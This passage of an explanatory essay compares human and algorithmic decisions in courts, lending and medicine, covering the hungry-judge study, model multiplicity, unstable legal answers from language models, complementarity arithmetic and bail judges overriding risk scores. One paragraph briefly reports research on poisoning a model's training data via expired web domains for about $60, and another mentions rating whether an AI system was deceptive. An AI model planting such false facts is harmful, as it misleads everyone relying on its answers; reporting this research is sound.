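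Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found that the length of cases could explain the pattern even if judges aren't tired and nobody plans the case order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who makes no errors, hears cases in random order, and won't start a case that would run past the break. With five minutes left, 46 percent of the unfavourable cases would still fit but only 12 percent of the favourable ones. The last cases in a session are therefore mostly refusals, while longer cases, which are more often favourable, wait until after the meal. The simulated rate of favourable rulings fell steeply towards the break and jumped after it, much as the real rate had.

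The simulation assumes that the judge can roughly estimate how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about the next case. Without that assumption, Glöckner's simulation could produce a drop of only about 15 percent, which came from the original study leaving out the last 5 percent of cases in each session. The simulation shows that a perfectly fair judge could have produced most of the pattern, but it doesn't prove that hunger had no effect.

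The size of the effect is another reason to doubt it. The psychologist Daniel Lakens wrote that if hunger affected people this strongly, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), a much larger study, found a far smaller effect in 96,318 bail decisions by 41 judges in an American city. With differences between cases accounted for, release rates fell by about 6 percentage points before lunch and again before dinner. The rates did not recover after the meal and stayed flat for the rest of the shift, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that food and rest restore a judge's patience.

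Chatziathanasiou objects to how often writers on AI and law cite the Israeli study. Almost any software would look good next to a court that frees people according to when the judges last ate, so an agency that believes the study will compare the software with a worse court than the one it has. Kahneman and colleagues also listed the time since the last meal among the influences on professional judgement, but neither their audits nor the asylum figures depend on that claim.

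### Whether disagreement is arbitrary

In a real court, some variation between judges comes from differences in the cases, and some comes from differences in leniency that the law allows. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed research on judges and risk scores, treat leniency as a preference between two kinds of error. A strict judge would rather hold people who would have done no harm than release someone who goes on to commit a crime, and a lenient judge has the opposite preference. The reviewers add that these differences need not be irrational, although political views can also distort how judges read the evidence.

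If the law lets judges choose their own thresholds, two judges with different thresholds may both be applying it correctly. Their decisions are arbitrary because they treat similar cases differently, but each judge can give relevant reasons. The defendant's outcome still depends on which judge hears the case, which Robert Jackson, then the US Attorney General, called "repugnant to one's sense of justice" in 1940.

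The Swiss figures fit this description well. When the parties are ranked from strict to lenient, their judges' decisions and their members of parliament's votes on asylum give exactly the same order. Parliament elects the judges and tries to give each party a fair share of the seats, so the country has more or less chosen to have judges who disagree. But deciding a refugee claim means judging whether one person meets a legal definition, which leaves less room for a judge's general view of immigration than sentencing leaves for a judge's view of punishment.

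In the New York bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, stricter judges detained extra people from all along the range of predicted risk. If judges differed only in leniency, a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus the next most dangerous defendants. Some of the extra people detained may have been dangerous for reasons missing from the data, but differences in leniency alone can't explain the pattern.

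The reasons judges give can also be a poor guide to how they decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail in which, for 75.5 percent of participants, the rule that best fitted their decisions used only two factors. In American trademark cases, courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors, but only two appear to affect the outcome. A judge who relies on two factors may be consistent, and may well be right, but the other reasons in the judgment don't explain the decision.

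The remedy depends on the source of the variation. Training might help judges who misread evidence, and a common threshold would reduce differences in leniency. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended more training and stronger independent appeals, and rejected quotas. A quota would bring two judges' grant rates together without making them agree about individual applicants. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, warned that people may have to live with some of the inconsistency, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

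An algorithm imposes a common threshold. Montana's committee, for example, chose one cutoff between release levels for the whole state. This is fairer to defendants who would otherwise have faced different judges' thresholds, but if the cutoff is wrong, it affects every defendant in the state at once.

### Equally accurate models with opposite answers

Kahneman and colleagues wrote that a formula "will always return the same output for any given input". This is true of a points system or a credit model, but the choice of formula can be partly accidental. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that training a model means fitting many versions to past data and keeping the one with the smallest error. Often several versions predict almost equally well but give different results for some people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

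Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers, and each classifies 800 correctly. Model A gives more weight to time in the current job, and model B to missed bills. Both models get the same 150 borrowers wrong, and each gets another 50 wrong that the other classifies correctly. Since each answer is a yes or a no, the models disagree about only those 100 borrowers. If they had no errors in common, they would disagree about 400.

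Algorithm A refuses a loan to an applicant named Ana, who has just changed jobs but has never missed a bill. Algorithm B would approve her. The lender keeps A because it happened to do slightly better on the borrowers set aside for testing. Ana now gets the same refusal every time she applies, and the lender can truthfully tell her that the reason is her short time in the job. By the usual measure, these decisions contain no noise, but Ana lost the loan because of which borrowers happened to be in the test sample, which has nothing to do with her.

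The two similarly accurate models in Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment scored most applicants differently. Many of those differences may have been a single point on a ten-point scale, which would matter only near a cutoff. Hand-built scores involve similar choices. The Public Safety Assessment's developers appear to have estimated each factor's weight statistically and then rounded it to a whole number to make scoring easier. A weight of 1.4 becomes 1 and a weight of 1.6 becomes 2, and this rounding can affect whether someone at the edge of a category must check in every month.

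This kind of arbitrariness is easier to detect than a judge's, because the lender can run both models on every applicant and see where they disagree, while nobody can rerun a hearing with a different judge. The lender can then average the models' predictions or pass those applications to a loan officer. It is uncertain whether the loan officer would do better on those cases, since the models probably disagree most about people who are hard to classify.

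### When everyone uses the same system

Human inconsistency has one advantage for people who can apply more than once. Suppose a borrower who would repay applies to ten lenders, and the staff at each wrongly refuse such borrowers one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in ten million. If all ten lenders instead use the same model, and it has the same error rate, all of them will refuse the same one in five of these borrowers.

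The average lender makes as many mistakes in both cases, but in the second the mistakes all fall on the same people. This is the shared exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman. In practice, human lenders' mistakes are correlated too, because loan officers share prejudices and read the same credit files, so the real difference is smaller than in these figures.

Whether variety in decisions is worth having depends on how many chances a person gets. A job applicant can apply elsewhere, but a defendant has one bail hearing and an asylum seeker usually has one first decision, so inconsistency leaves their outcomes partly to chance. A shared system is also easier to correct, because fixing a fault once fixes it for every institution that uses the system, while ten lenders' habits have to be corrected separately.

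### Language models that change their answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are less consistent than a credit model. They write text one fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model reads a file on a tenancy dispute and gives the tenant a 55 percent chance of being named the winner and the landlord 45 percent. If a clerk submitted the same file ten times, the model would name the landlord about four or five times.

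An operator can tell the software always to pick the most likely fragment, which removes most of this variation but not the sensitivity to wording. If the clerk puts the landlord's letter before the tenant's and the tenant's chance of winning drops from 55 to 49 percent, the ruling reverses. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme reported this problem in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which cites that paper, examines how easily argument can sway models used as legal decision tools. A good judge is also open to persuasion, but it becomes a problem when a model follows the better-written brief instead of the better argument.

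In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, a panel speaker attributed the models' inconsistency to "inherently random and arbitrary choices" in their design. She also cited research by Google computer scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains and posting doctored material on them. The model would then repeat the error consistently, so asking it the same question many times would not reveal it.

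Ordinary instability in an algorithm's answers is easy to measure. An agency can run each test file through the algorithm a hundred times with the documents in different orders and count how often the answer changes. By comparison, the audits at the two financial firms took up half a day for about 120 employees.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on questions about what is reasonable, such as how long a traffic stop may last or how much notice a landlord should give. The models' answers clustered tightly, while people's varied widely. On the landlord question, most of the models answered 24. The models' typical answer was often within the human range. Models and people differed significantly in direction on nineteen questions, but the gap was extreme on only four of them.

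These findings are compatible with unstable answers to legal disputes. A figure such as 24 hours' notice probably appears many times in models' training text, while a close dispute between two parties has no stock answer. The clustering also makes the problem that worries Creel and Hellman harder to avoid, because institutions that buy from different suppliers may still get the same answers.

### Models and people on the same legal material

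Agreement among models doesn't show that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three human annotators graded written reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, including how comprehensive it was. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another at 0.41 and the people at only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But each model's grades correlated only weakly with the average human grade (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that "reliability is not validity", and that the models were following a shared pattern of their own.

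The conclusion is sound as a warning, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The three human graders barely agreed with one another, with agreement of 0.09, so their average was mostly noise. Even a grader who perfectly captured whatever they had in common would correlate with that average at only about 0.5. The human grades were also a doubtful standard, since the graders scored reasoning almost the same for comprehensiveness whether it led to a correct or a wrong prediction of the court's decision.

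A professional exam is a firmer standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and members of the chamber marked the answers. The models averaged 72 percent for factual correctness but less than 40 percent for legal reasoning. One of the human judges said an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When a model marked the exams, its grades differed substantially from the members' grades. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do, but the difference in grades is still a reason to check an automatic marker against people before relying on it.

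In the most direct comparison with sitting judges, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The case is an appeal in a war crimes prosecution, based on a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It has four versions, in which the defendant is either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not. The portrayal, which the law treats as irrelevant, swayed the federal judges more.

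By the argument that human judgement is arbitrary, the model clearly did better, because the judges let an irrelevant cue influence their answer to a legal question. But a Washington Post column, reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the result shows either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Fallibility seems the better explanation in an appeal about whether a lower court applied the law correctly, because the defendant's character has no bearing on that. It would be a weaker explanation in sentencing, where many legal systems allow the judge to consider the defendant's character.

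The experiment is small, with about eight judges for each version of a single case. GPT-4o is one model, so running it many times shows how consistent that model is, whereas the 31 judges each bring their own view of the law. Replacing them with GPT-4o would remove the influence of sympathy and apply one view of precedent in every courtroom. Posner has argued that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

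## When a reviewer makes the system's decisions more accurate

The war-crimes experiment compared a model with judges who each decided alone. In human review, the person and the system work on the same case, so the reviewer's effect on accuracy depends on what happens when the two disagree.

On yes-or-no questions, review makes decisions more accurate if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This doesn't require the reviewer to reach any particular level of accuracy overall. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a caseworker would get 60 right alone. If she overrides the system three times and is right twice, the number of correct decisions rises to 91.

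### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They code each case with three digits, which show in order whether the reviewer's own view, the system's output and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The code 101 is a corrected error, and 010 is a spoiled output. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of their clinical datasets. In one, radiologists read knee scans with advice from a simulated system. In the other, endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, classified growths in video clips with advice from a real system.

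| Code | Reviewer's view | System | Final decision | Knee scans | Colorectal clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
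| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

The accuracy of the final decisions is the combined share of the four patterns that end in 1. The system's accuracy is the combined share of the four with 1 in the middle. Two patterns, 011 and 111, belong to both groups and cancel when one subtracts, which leaves

final accuracy − system accuracy = Pr(101) − Pr(010) + Pr(001) − Pr(110)

The first two terms are corrections minus spoiled outputs. The last two cover the unusual cases in which the reviewer and the system had the same answer but the final decision was different. Campagner and colleagues call the absence of such cases Agreement. Under that condition, the last two terms are zero and only the correction test remains.

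The theorem concerns complementarity, a stricter standard that requires the final decisions to be more accurate than both the system alone and the reviewer alone. Subtracting the reviewer's accuracy from that of the final decisions leaves Pr(011) − Pr(100), plus the same two odd terms. Under Agreement, complementarity therefore holds exactly when Pr(101) is greater than Pr(010) and Pr(011) is greater than Pr(100). The reviewer must be right more often than not both when insisting and when giving way. If the system alone is more accurate than the reviewer alone, the condition about insisting is enough, because decisions that beat the system also beat the reviewer.

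An agency can run the accuracy test without recording reviewers' initial judgments, because the four terms add up to correct overrides minus incorrect ones. The initial judgments help explain the result by showing whether reviewers had the right answer and gave it up.

### Knee scans and colorectal clips

The radiologists corrected 202 of the system's errors but overturned 238 of its correct outputs, a net loss of 36 correct decisions. The odd cases accounted for another 10. With 46 fewer correct decisions in 1,548 readings, accuracy fell from 0.80 for the system alone to 0.77, still slightly above the 0.76 the radiologists reached without advice. When they kept to their own view against the system, they were right 46 percent of the time.

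The endoscopists corrected 954 of the system's errors and changed 251 correct outputs to wrong ones, a net gain of 703 correct decisions. When they overrode the system, they were right 79 percent of the time. Unusual cases added another 72 correct decisions, and accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.80.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), which reports the colorectal study, examines how the endoscopists managed this. The system's label could change while a clip played, and the endoscopists treated a changing label as a sign that the system was unsure. Where they had earlier disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 89 percent of the time if it seemed very confident, but only 28 percent of the time if it seemed to have very low confidence. Their reading of its confidence was sound, as the system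 was right 91 percent of the time in the first group of clips and 67 percent in the second.

The gain is smaller than it looks, though. The figure of 0.73 counts the system as wrong whenever an endoscopist described its opinion as uncertain or had not noticed one. These cases made up about 1,500 of 10,584 readings and more than half of the errors counted against the system. When the endoscopists perceived a definite answer from the system, that answer was right 84.9 percent of the time. When a program interpreted the output instead, with "uncertain" still counted as wrong, the system scored 79.3 percent, less than a percentage point below the endoscopists' 80.2 percent.

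If the endoscopists matched the system's 84.9 percent accuracy on the readings where it gave a definite answer, their overall accuracy of 80.2 percent means they got about 52 percent of the other readings right. If they did better than that on the other readings, they did worse than the system where it gave a definite answer. They probably did do better, since they averaged 77 percent without any advice, although the lesions that left the system undecided may have been unusually hard. If so, the gain came mainly from the endoscopists deciding cases that the system had left open, which is more like taking referrals from the system than checking its decisions.

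The timing also makes the patterns harder to interpret. The endoscopists gave their first views at least two weeks before they saw the same clips with advice, so some changes of mind were just the ordinary variation in a person's judgment from one occasion to another.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, who collected the knee readings, reported in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023) that radiologists with advice were significantly more accurate than the system alone. Their analysis included scans on which the radiologists saw the advice before forming a view, which the 2026 counts can't include because there is no first view to record. But the 2023 accuracies are also higher for most of the scans on which the radiologists formed a view first, so the two papers don't fully agree. The knee counts illustrate the arithmetic well but are weak evidence about radiologists.

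### What separates the successes from the failures

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical datasets, and in three of them the final decisions were more accurate than the system's. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show how often doctors kept their own answer when they were right and the system was wrong, and how often they kept it when they were wrong and the system was right.

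| Task | Doctors alone | System alone | Final | Corrected | Spoiled | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 | 86% | 59% |
| Bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 | 85% | 63% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 | 85% | 66% |
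| Spine X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 | 90% | 19% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 | 78% | 66% |
| Colorectal clips | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 | 64% | 23% |

Review lowered accuracy in all four datasets where the system was better than the doctors, and raised it in all three where the doctors were at least slightly better. Campagner and colleagues call the first situation a dominance trap and suggest that a strong system discourages doctors from correcting it.

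Their counts don't support that explanation very well. In the four failures, doctors who correctly disagreed with the system kept their answer at least 84 percent of the time, far more often than the endoscopists with the colorectal clips, but they also kept most of their wrong answers. The doctors reading spine X-rays switched to the system's answer in four out of five cases when they were wrong, and hardly ever when they were right. Their accuracy rose ten points, though on only 288 readings.

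In the ulcerative colitis data, doctors who disagreed with the system were nearly as likely to stick to their own judgment when they were wrong as when they were right. Review still improved accuracy because the doctors were more accurate than the system, and more of the disagreements came from the system's errors than from theirs.

Five of the seven systems were simulated, including all four failures. Researchers who simulate a system choose which cases it gets wrong, so its errors may lack the cues that helped the endoscopists. Seven datasets are too few to tell whether this matters.

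The test also counts every error equally, but missing an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, is worse than removing a harmless growth. If an agency thinks a missed adenoma is three times as bad, it should give triple weight to each miss that a reviewer corrects or causes. The expert endoscopists seem to have weighed errors in roughly this way, since they accepted wrong advice that a growth was an adenoma more readily than novices did.

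Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe further limits of the complementarity test. It can't be applied until the true answer is known, so it doesn't help a doctor decide about a current patient. Complementarity is also relative, so a bad reviewer and a bad system can achieve it by doing better together than either does alone, even if their joint decisions are still bad. The test also ignores the size of the gain and the effort needed to achieve it. In the ulcerative colitis data, doctors using the system scored about one and a half points higher than doctors alone, which may not be worth the extra time per patient.

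### When the output is a number

Overrides of a number can be partly right, so counting them is not enough. Suppose a system estimates how many days patients will need in a nursing home. Its estimates are unbiased and their error variance, the average squared miss, is 100, so a typical miss is 10 days. Reviewers know things that the records omit, such as whether a daughter lives at home and can help. Perfect use of this private information would remove 20 from the error variance. But a reviewer also reacts to things that have no bearing on recovery, and this noise adds 30. The result is

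100 − 20 + 30 = 110

The reviewer knows something real and useful, and the estimates still get worse.

Now suppose three reviewers each adjust the estimate without consulting one another, and the agency uses the average. They all know about the daughter, so averaging leaves that part of the adjustment intact. Their noise partly cancels, because the variance of an average of three independent errors is a third of the variance of one. Noise now adds 10, and the error variance is 100 − 20 + 10 = 90. The averaged adjustments therefore improve the estimates, although each reviewer's adjustments alone would make them worse.

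The gain depends on the reviewers' noise being independent. If half of it came from something that affects all three reviewers, such as an alarming phrase in the notes, averaging would leave that half at 15 and reduce the other half to 5. The noise would then add 20, cancelling the benefit of the private information.

A single reviewer can also help if the agency applies only part of each adjustment. If it applies 40 percent, the noise contributes 0.16 × 30 = 4.8, and the unused private information contributes 0.36 × 20 = 7.2. With the 80 that nobody can remove, the total is 92, nearly as low as with three reviewers.

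All of this assumes that the 20 exists, which an agency would have to establish. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a test. The agency groups cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can tell apart, then checks whether the reviewers' estimates correlate with the outcomes within each group. If patients who look identical in the records stay longer when the reviewer expected them to, the reviewer has information that those algorithms lack. A simple formula fitted to the reviewers' estimates within each group then predicts better than any algorithm in the class. With the formula, reviewers also don't have to judge how far to move the number.

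### Why the two sides must make different mistakes

A reviewer can correct a system only where the reviewer is right and the system is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of such cases the opportunity, and the share where the system is right and the reviewer is wrong the risk. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a reviewer alone in 75, the risk is five percentage points higher than the opportunity.

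| Overlap between their errors | Opportunity | Risk | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer makes all the system's errors and five more | 0 | 5 | 80 |
| Their errors are unrelated | 15 | 20 | 95 |
| They never err on the same case | 20 | 25 | 100 |

The risk exceeds the opportunity by five in every row because the system and the reviewer differ in accuracy by five. The overlap between their errors determines how much there is to gain. In the top row, even the most careful reviewer cannot improve the system's decisions, only avoid making them worse.

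Shi and colleagues compared the majority answers of three paid raters with the answers of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was false, whether an AI system was being deceptive and whether its plan was unsafe. Without help, the raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of questions, while Sonnet was right and the raters wrong on 15.5 percent. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. The raters' errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60), so the raters were a more useful second opinion than another model.

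These figures probably overstate the potential gain in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models did poorly. The gain was also hard to achieve. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of settings for choosing between the raters' answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than relying on whichever of the two was more accurate. Help from a model also made the raters' errors more like the model's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7 percent of the time, while raters who saw a list of its suggested answers were right only 20.6 percent of the time.

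Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, explain why overlapping errors are a problem even for a rational person. In their model, a forecaster has an estimate and sees the system's, but doesn't know how closely the system's estimates follow the truth. A forecaster who knew this could benefit from any new information in the system's estimates, but without that knowledge needs a way of combining the two that can't turn out worse than ignoring the system.

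Byun and Wilder proved that such a rule exists if the system's estimates have at least some minimum relation to the truth and the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions. If the errors tend in the same direction, a rule exists only when

γ < δ × (noisy share of the forecaster's estimates)

Here γ is the greatest possible covariance between the forecaster's errors and the system's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the system's estimates and the truth. The noisy share is the fraction of variation in the forecaster's estimates that is error. If δ is 0.4 and the noisy share is a quarter, γ has to stay below 0.1. The limit is lower for a more precise forecaster, who therefore has less room to use a system that tends to make the same mistakes.

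Byun and Wilder then measured how closely people's errors matched those of two older language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The correlation was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Much of the 0.96 is probably due to chance outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted. Telling the models to reason against the obvious answer lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, the only negative correlation that any prompt produced. With that prompt, combining human and model predictions of the experiments' results cut the human forecasters' squared error by about 6 percent. This compares the combination with the person alone, who in most settings is easier to beat than a good system.

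### Why a more accurate system raises the bar

As a system becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. Suppose a reviewer's own judgment is right 75 percent of the time, however accurate the system is, and their errors are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, then in every 100 cases the reviewer can correct 15 errors and spoil 20 correct outputs. To break even, a reviewer who disagrees with the system must be 1.33 times as likely to stand by their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer can correct 7.5 errors and spoil 22.5 correct outputs, so the ratio must be 3. At 99 percent, it must be 33. In general, the break-even ratio is the odds that the system is right divided by the odds that the reviewer is.

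In the clinical datasets, the ratio was 1.1 for the knee scans, 2.7 for the colorectal clips and 4.7 for the spine X-rays. Even at a ratio of 4.7, the doctors would have reduced the accuracy of a system that was right 99 percent of the time.

Improving the system can also make the same numerical adjustment harmful. If the nursing-home agency starts recording who lives with each patient, the system's error variance falls to 85, and the reviewers' private information can reduce it by only 5 instead of 20. The three reviewers add as much noise as before, so their review raises the variance to 90.

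In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident were true. Each account came with a verdict from an invented lie detector, which was right 54 percent of the time for one group and 89 percent for the other. The researchers scored the judgements by the chance that a person would rate a random true account as more truthful than a random lie, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the weaker detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, which is not a significant difference. With the stronger one, people scored 0.76 and the detector 0.90.

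Since people without help generally do no better than chance at spotting lies, the strong detector must have helped them a lot. They still lost much of the possible gain by departing from its verdicts. They moved furthest from its verdict when it was most confident that someone was lying, perhaps because calling a person a liar feels like a serious step. Even those with the strong detector rated their own performance slightly higher than the detector's. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* adds that people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and that they underestimate good systems even after seeing the statistics.

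Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how the benefit of combining a person with a system changes as the system improves. They treat the benefit of advice as the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. When the person and the system draw mostly on different evidence, the two together do best for a while, until the system becomes so accurate that the penalty outweighs what the person adds. When they share most of their evidence, which people tend to count twice, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the system alone. They conclude that the system alone eventually does best if people don't get better at using advice.

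That conclusion depends on how good the system can become. A system that uses only recorded facts stops improving once it has extracted everything the records contain. In the original nursing-home example, that leaves 20 units of error that only someone who knows about the daughter can remove. Whether the agency gets any of that improvement depends on how much noise that person's judgment adds.

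## What happened when officials overrode risk scores

Bail judges in one American city have used a risk score since the mid-2000s, and federal probation officers have overridden their risk scores tens of thousands of times. These records are better evidence about human review than most experiments, because the officials were deciding what would happen to real people. They are harder to interpret, though, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Every bail study has to work around this gap, known as the selective labels problem, and differences in how they do so explain part of the disagreement between their results.

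### New York's judges compared with a model

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared the bail decisions of New York City judges with those of a model the judges had never used. They concluded that a key problem was judges responding to noise as if it were signal. In simulations, the model's choices cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime.

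The comparison pools all the judges, so it measures error only if they all weighed safety against liberty in the same way and had the same private information. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, drops those assumptions and tests whether any preferences and private information could justify each judge's decisions.

Suppose a judge releases defendants with long records of missed court dates, and 40 percent of them miss court again. The same judge detains some defendants of the same race with clean records. The outcomes of similar people who came before other judges show that at most 25 percent of those detained would have missed court. A judge who detains everyone above some level of risk can't produce this pattern, whatever the level and whatever private facts went into the estimate, because the detained would then be at least as risky as the released.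 The test assumes that the judge treats a defendant's record only as evidence of risk. We would need a different test for a judge who thought people with long records deserved jail regardless of risk.

At least 20 percent of the city's judges failed the test, which catches only those whose decisions have no other explanation. According to Rambachan's 2022 draft, their mistakes were concentrated among the highest-risk and lowest-risk defendants, whom they treated as more alike than they were. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases never made the outcome worse and improved it by up to 20 percent, on a measure that combines missed court dates with detention. Replacing the judges in every case had mixed effects, and made the outcome up to 25 percent worse under some ways of weighing the two harms. These are worst-case estimates, but they suggest that judges who decide the obvious cases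 poorly can still be useful for defendants in the middle of the risk scale.

### How to compare a judge with a score

Judges in the New York studies worked without the model, so those studies can't show whether a judge who has a score improves on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 on new arrest. Judges overrode the tool in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

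The law in that city requires bail judges to consider only pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The city is a fairer test than most because judges there can't justify an override as punishment or deterrence.

A judge may override the tool for two quite different reasons. One is a dislike of its cutoff, and the other is a disagreement about who is dangerous. To isolate the second, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants, and 16 percent of those go on to miss court or get arrested. On paper, the researchers release the 85 with the lowest scores instead. If 14 percent of that group would have got into trouble, the judge's choices cost two points:

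judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate = 16 − 14 = 2

A judge who finds the tool too strict but agrees with its ranking would release the same 85 people and score zero, so any difference must come from ranking people differently.

The 85 defendants the tool would release will include some whom the judge detained, so the researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved. Cases go to whichever judge is on shift, so judges who work the same shift see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate for all low scorers. The researchers plot the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, fit a line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100 percent. They repeat this for a series of score cutoffs.

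The estimated share of judges who did worse than the tool depends heavily on what the researchers assumed about detained defendants. When they instead assumed the best and then the worst about every one of them, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

### Most judges made the predictions worse

Using the rota gives a much clearer answer. The judges' choices raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15 percent of the usual rate, or some 300 extra incidents a year. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the 69 percent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

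Releasing everybody would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent. Releasing only the 84.5 percent of defendants the tool recommended for release would have led to a rate of 13.8 percent, so at that cutoff the tool improved on releasing everybody by less than a percentage point. The people the judges actually released had a higher rate than either, 15.9 percent. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that the people they detained would have had a lower rate, about 9 percent.

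This strange result depends on how well the fitted line predicts. If the true rate for everybody were one standard error higher, at 15.7 percent, the estimated rate for the detained would be about 15 percent, close to that of the released. Even then, the judges' choice of whom to detain would have done almost nothing to prevent misconduct.

Cash bail may be partly to blame. The study counts defendants as released if they paid bail, so when a judge set bail, release depended partly on whether the defendant could afford it. The risk report did not include defendants' finances, and the weaker judges did particularly badly when they set bail.

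Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the judges had a different aim, since they may have cared more about violence than about missed court dates. The result barely changed for violent arrests alone, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its social cost. The less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the tool did, and the accurate judges were more likely to be in that third.

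Rambachan's estimate of 20 percent seems much more favorable to judges than the estimate from Angelova and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the standard of proof. Rambachan allows for any preferences and private information that could explain a judge's decisions, while Angelova and colleagues take the law's aim as given and compare how close the judges and the algorithm came to it.

### What set the better judges apart

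About 10 percent of the 62 judges did better than the tool. A few would appear better by luck, so the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who was one point worse than the tool in the first half was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second, so the differences were fairly stable. The estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to identify the six or so best, so the researchers instead separated the judges who were very likely worse than the tool from the rest.

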